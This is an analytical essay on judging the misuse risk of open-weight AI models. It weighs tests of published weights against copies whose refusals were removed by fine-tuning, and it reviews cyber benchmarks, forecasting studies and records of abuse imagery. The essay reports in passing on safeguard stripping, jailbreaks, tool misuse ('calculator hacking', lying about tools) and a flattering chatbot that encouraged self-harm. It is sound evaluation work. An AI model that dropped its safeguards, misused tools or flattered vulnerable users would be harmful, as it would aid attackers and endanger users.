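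The closed models did much better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, at 76.5% and 78.0%, but OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting flaws. Attackers who can't complete registration gain a great deal from GLM-5.3, so the marginal risk from those attackers is much larger than the closed models' scores suggest.

The scores also show how much ability a test of published weights can miss. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 in June would have had no direct evidence that more training could more than double its ExploitBench score. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training, but a well-resourced group might have been able to do something similar with GLM-5.2's weights, which were already public.

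Z.ai spent the two weeks on extra safety evaluation while its security partners used the model, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service to others, so it doesn't require one from someone running a private copy.

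The delay gave the partners a chance to find and fix some flaws first. But two weeks is only about a tenth of the lead that AISI estimated defenders get from closed models. There is also no sign that the delay made the weights less capable. The ExploitBench and CyberGym scores on the published model card match those Z.ai announced on August 14, so either the extra work left these abilities intact or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests.

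AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had cut the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. But in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it still matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as released, through an API. Kimi refused nothing, so leaving its refusals on probably didn't lower its score much. Anyone can now download a model that does about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, without the protections that Anthropic puts around Mythos 5.

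AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model could do the same by around mid-2027.

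This is a problem for rules that depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed those models, and only light measures for releases well below them. By mid-2027, a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro might be far enough behind to qualify for the light measures, although it would be no less able to break into a company's network than it is today.

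## Which configuration best predicts real-world harm

A test can show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is able to break into a simulated company. The harm it does in the world also depends on how many people try to misuse it, which version they run and what else they need to succeed. An evaluator choosing what to test would ideally know which configuration's scores have best matched later harm.

### What a proper test would involve

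A score's *predictive validity* is how well it forecasts a later outcome. To measure it, researchers could score each of a few dozen open-weight models in five configurations: as published, in its recommended setup, with its refusals removed, after malicious fine-tuning, and after ordinary fine-tuning. They would record the scores before anyone knew the outcome. A year or two later, they would count the harm people had done with each model and see which configuration's scores had best predicted it.

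No published study appears to have tested which configuration best predicts real-world harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict how models behave in the real world. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones, which suggests that some harms appear only once people use a model.

The test would be hard to run. Someone investigating a crime may never learn which model the offender used, let alone its system prompt or whether its refusals were intact. Popular models will tend to cause more harm because more people use them, and nobody can count the users of private copies. There are also few models to compare. If scores and harm had a correlation of 0.6 across 20 models (1 would be a perfect match), the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide a range to tell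 a good predictor from a poor one.

Researchers would also have to pick a safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) found that three benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of them, R-Judge and AgentHarm, had a correlation of only 0.02, so they can't both be good predictors of the same harm. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of 21 models. AgentHarm correlated much more strongly (0.72) with a separate jailbreak test, which makes sense because both measure compliance with harmful requests.

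A compliance rate may combine several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of a well-known set of safety tests, found that several underlying traits predicted models' responses far better than a single trait did. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons might therefore still help with harassment.

Scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the configuration. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research in which AI graders overestimated the success of attacks by a factor of three to four, depending on the model. It also cites evidence that many safety scores closely follow general capability. If a score predicted harm, researchers would need to check that it improved on predictions based on capability alone.

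### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

The study that comes closest to a real test of prediction used closed models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

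They compared these forecasts with ones based on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Most refusal tests resemble the challenging prompts, because evaluators choose requests that are likely to cause trouble. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Forecasts based on the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both percentages are rough, because the comparison covers only nine categories of disallowed content over a few releases.

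The simulation had less of an advantage when rates changed little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as if it were a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real one, such as how tools behaved. With a perfectly matched setup, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using conversations with an older model added much less error to the worst forecasts than getting the configuration slightly wrong.

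Outsiders can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for three GPT-5 models were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. They were much worse for misbehaviour involving agents and tools, which the old conversations rarely include. The tests and the live product both ran with all of OpenAI's protections.

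Evaluators could try the same thing with an open-weight model by replaying public conversations through the published weights, the recommended setup and a few fine-tuned copies. A company hosting the model could then compare the forecasts with its own logs. This would show which configuration best predicts misbehaviour on that company's service, but not what people do with private copies. Misbehaviour also doesn't always cause harm, since the user may ignore the reply.

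### Recorded harm from altered image models

Without a proper test, the best alternative is to look at which configurations were behind known cases of harm. The clearest record concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online and works to have it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open-source models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make it with AI. In December 2025, the charity's analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 specially trained models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such images.

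The table shows how much AI-generated material the charity's analysts identified.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

The report and video counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The image counts for 2025 and 2026 come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 2024 image count is the foundation's two-year total minus the 2025 material and the 13 videos.

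Whether harm appears to be rising or falling depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2025, reports more than doubled and videos rose more than 260-fold, but the number of images fell by about a third. A researcher who compared safety scores only with image counts would have thought the problem was shrinking. The charity's analysts believe some offenders switched from images to video after several open-source video models came out in 2025. The charity also cautions that its video count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

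This record supports testing altered models, specifically after malicious fine-tuning, because offenders train image models to produce particular people and acts as well as to stop refusing. But altered models may also be popular because offenders want to avoid being identified. The charity's analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud-based models, and some forums ban people who use them, because the companies might be able to identify users. A hosted model that complied with every request might still attract few of these offenders, and its compliance rate would not predict that.

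Image models may also be a poor guide to language models. An abusive image is harmful as soon as it exists, whereas a written answer about hacking or weapons does little harm until someone acts on it. A home computer can also run and retrain an image model, but not the largest language models.

Other records of faked images don't identify the tool. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked or manipulated a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have come from "nudify" apps, which their makers have already set up to produce such images. Researchers can't attribute the harm to a configuration without knowing which models those apps run.

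### Recorded harm from language models

Evidence of criminal use of open language models is much more limited. Axios reported in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Someone running a copy with its refusals removed would have little need for a jailbreak, so at least some of these hackers were probably using the published weights. These discussions don't show how many people were harmed, however.

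The same article quotes Jason Baker, a security consultant, who thought that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not very good. Baker thought criminals' skill at using AI hadn't caught up with their ambitions. If so, removing GLM-5.2's refusals would have helped many of them only a little. Baker spoke before Z.ai and Moonshot released much stronger models, so this may no longer be true.

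The clearest case of harm to ordinary chatbot users is the GPT-4o update that flattered people and encouraged self-harm. GPT-4o was a closed model running as its developer intended, with no attacker involved. No comparable record seems to exist for an open-weight chatbot, possibly because these chatbots do less damage, fewer people use them, or nobody has collected the cases.

### Why private copies are missing from the record

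Misuse of hosted models is sometimes discovered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) refers to the September 2026 revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had logs to search.

Uneven detection can badly distort the record of misuse. In a hypothetical example, criminals misuse hosted models 100 times and private copies 100 times. Companies detect 40 of the hosted cases, and investigators happen to discover two of the private ones. The record then contains 42 cases, 95% of them from hosted models, even though half the misuse involved private copies.

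Collections of news reports have a similar problem. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but notes that the underlying database depends on media coverage and combines harm to reputations and rights with safety failures. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a mistake by ChatGPT than about fraud committed with an altered copy of Qwen.

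The bias is smaller when the model's output circulates publicly. Analysts can find an abusive image even if the offender made it offline, and hidden data in the file sometimes identifies the model. The Internet Watch Foundation still expects to see only part of the material because offenders also share it through encrypted networks. But when someone asks a private model for help with a cyberattack, investigators may find the damage and no trace of the model.

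The record is therefore most useful for imagery. For language models, a low count is weak evidence that altered copies cause little harm, and it isn't evidence that they cause much harm.

### A simple model of expected harm

Since nobody has measured the harm directly, evaluators have to estimate it from its parts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. To make refusal rates more informative, they suggest multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests:

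*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence*

If a model refuses two kinds of request equally often, but people make one kind a hundred times as often, the model will answer a hundred times as many requests of that kind.

For an open-weight model, the estimate also has to include which configuration people use and how much the answers help them:

*expected harm = the sum, over all configurations, of attempts × compliance rate × capability*

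Capability here means the chance that an attempt succeeds once the model has answered. An evaluator comparing different kinds of harm would also need to multiply by severity, because a successful bomb attack is much worse than a successful prank. Only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

The following invented numbers describe two models. For simplicity, they assume that removing a model's refusals doesn't affect its capability.

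| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Compliance rate as published | 5% | 60% |
| Compliance rate with refusals removed | 95% | 95% |

If an evaluator tests only the published weights, A looks far safer. Out of 1,000 attempts, A would produce 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30 successes, and B would produce 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.4 = 240. With the refusals removed, A would produce 570 and B only 380. Each test is accurate for its own configuration, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more dangerous.

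In reality, some people will use the published weights and others an altered copy. If *s* is the share of attempts that use the published weights, the harm per attempt is:

*Model A: 0.6 × (0.05s + 0.95(1 − s)) = 0.57 − 0.54s*

*Model B: 0.4 × (0.60s + 0.95(1 − s)) = 0.38 − 0.14s*

The two are equal when 0.19 = 0.40*s*, so *s* is 47.5%.

| Share of attempts using the published weights | Successes with A per 1,000 attempts | Successes with B per 1,000 attempts |
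|---|---|---|
| 0% | 570 | 380 |
| 25% | 435 | 345 |
| 47.5% | 313.5 | 313.5 |
| 75% | 165 | 275 |
| 100% | 30 | 240 |

If fewer than 47.5% of attempts use the published weights, A does more harm. If more than 47.5% do, B does more.

The tipping point depends on the other numbers. If attackers patiently reword their requests and get A's published weights to comply 30% of the time instead of 5%, the tipping point rises to 76%. If removing refusals cuts A's capability by a tenth but leaves B's intact, it falls to about 39%. An evaluator who tests only with single plain requests, or who makes a poor altered copy, could therefore rank the models wrongly even if they knew the share exactly.

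Nobody knows what share of harmful attempts use each configuration. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, notes that there is little empirical research on what leads users to adopt them. Counts of altered models show how many copies are available, not how many attempts use them. The police could record which model files they find on seized computers, though this would cover only people who get caught. Researchers would also need a separate share for each kind of crime, since fraudsters and bomb-makers may choose different configurations.

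The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although attackers can choose between open-weight models. If A and B are both available, attackers willing to download an altered copy will probably pick A, and the rest will pick B. Adding up the harm from each model separately would overstate the marginal risk of releasing the second one.

### The argument for judging by the altered model

The argument for basing the verdict on an altered copy has three premises:

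1. Removing a model's safeguards is cheap.
2. People who intend severe harm will remove them, or get a copy from someone who has.
3. A release is final.

The evidence for the first premise is very strong, since all 21 models in the *TAMPERBENCH* study lost their safeguards. An attacker may not need to collect harmful training examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the model itself wrote examples that others could use to strip its refusals. The main exception is the largest models, which need expensive hardware to run and retrain.

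The second premise is more doubtful. It seems true of the people who make abusive images, but some of the hackers discussing GLM-5.2 were apparently content with jailbreaks, and the people who misused Claude didn't use an open-weight model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that many of the terrorist uses of AI that people fear remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions.

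This is a good reason to doubt that a small terrorist group will retrain a model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will download an altered one, since downloading is free and takes little skill. The premise is therefore more plausible for copies with the refusals removed than for models trained to be dangerous.

The third premise, that a release can't be undone, is almost entirely true. Underestimating a model's danger is therefore worse than overestimating it, at least when the possible harm is severe. But we can't infer from the permanence of a release how likely people are to use an altered copy. Overestimating the danger also does harm, because defenders, researchers and companies lose a useful model.

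Together, the premises support a stricter standard for open releases. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. But the premises don't justify using the altered copy's score to forecast harm, because that score estimates what an attacker could do, and the expected harm also depends on how many people try.

### The argument from the typical user

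Most people who run a model don't want to misuse it. They want it to write code or answer questions, and probably leave its safeguards alone. The rival argument is that safety should therefore be judged by testing the published weights or the recommended setup, since these users will never run a maliciously trained copy.

The ChatGPT forecasts give this argument some support. Conversations that reflected ordinary use predicted changes in misbehaviour better than requests chosen to provoke it. An evaluator who wants to know how often something will go wrong needs a realistic sample of requests and a realistic configuration.

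The most widely used configuration does not necessarily cause the most harm. In a hypothetical population of one million users, 99% run the unaltered model and 1% run altered copies. If one in 100,000 of the first group causes serious harm, that makes about ten cases. If one in 100 of the second group does, that makes 100 cases, or about 91% of the total.

For misuse, evaluators should consider the typical attempt at misuse rather than the typical user. The typical attempt could involve an altered copy of the model for one crime and the published weights for another, so evaluators should test separately for different kinds of harm.

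### Rare catastrophic misuse

The record of past harm can't show which configuration best predicts a catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people averages 1,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year no deaths would be recorded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, and warns against taking this as evidence of safety.

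Analysts may also fail to imagine what will happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts can't list the catastrophes whose probabilities they would need to estimate. Even the most thorough test of an altered model covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

Testing after malicious fine-tuning is still the best choice for this kind of harm. A single successful attack could be disastrous, so it hardly matters how many people leave the model unaltered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this kind of testing. How strong an attacker to simulate is a matter of judgement. The doubts in CTC Sentinel are a reason to also report results for a refusal-removed copy, which a small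 group is more likely to have.

Researchers can make their expectations easier to check by publishing falsifiable predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) ends with nine such predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen. A prediction that named the model's configuration would be especially useful, because even one attack would then provide some evidence.

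### Common low-skill misuse

Fraud, harassment and simple hacking are common enough that evaluators could eventually check their forecasts. For now, they can at least test both the published weights and a copy with refusals removed to see whether the unknown share matters.

A fraudster might ask for a polite email from a bank about a locked account. The request looks innocent, so the published model might comply 90% of the time and the altered copy 95%. Even if every fraudster switched to the altered copy, only about 6% more requests would be answered. The evaluator could then test either configuration, and would learn more by studying how convincing the emails are.

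For openly abusive requests, however, if the published model complies with 10% and the altered copy with 95%, the expected harm could differ more than ninefold depending on which one people use. An evaluator who doesn't know what share of people use each should report both ends of that range.

The worst-case argument and the typical-user argument each fit only part of this category. The record of abusive imagery is strong evidence for testing altered models. Limited evidence suggests that many criminals who use language models rely on simple jailbreaks, which supports testing the published weights with a persistent user. The case for testing altered models will probably get stronger as they become easier to find and run.

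### Accidental harm

When a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose or encourages a depressed teenager's worst thoughts, nobody is trying to get past its safeguards. The number of attempts in the harm formula has to give way to the number of conversations:

*expected accidental harm = conversations × rate of harmful replies × chance that a harmful reply hurts someone*

All three numbers depend on the product people use, including its prompt, filters and any fine-tuning. The typical-user argument is convincing here, as long as the evaluator tests the deployed product, as with the bank's chatbot. The ChatGPT study is also most relevant to this question, because it measured ordinary conversations in a hosted product.

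Such a test needs a lot of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that if a bad reply occurs about three times in 100,000, an evaluator needs roughly 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. A service with ten million conversations a month would produce about 300 such replies, assuming one reply per conversation. A standard set of a few hundred harmful requests would be unlikely to reveal the problem, and choosing more extreme requests wouldn't show how often it occurs.

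Altered copies can also cause accidental harm. People download them to write violent fiction or to have a companion that doesn't lecture them, and some of those people will be vulnerable. For someone who confides in an uncensored companion, the altered copy is the product they ordinarily use. An evaluator concerned with their safety should test how the copy responds to distress, which a test of its weapons knowledge would not show.
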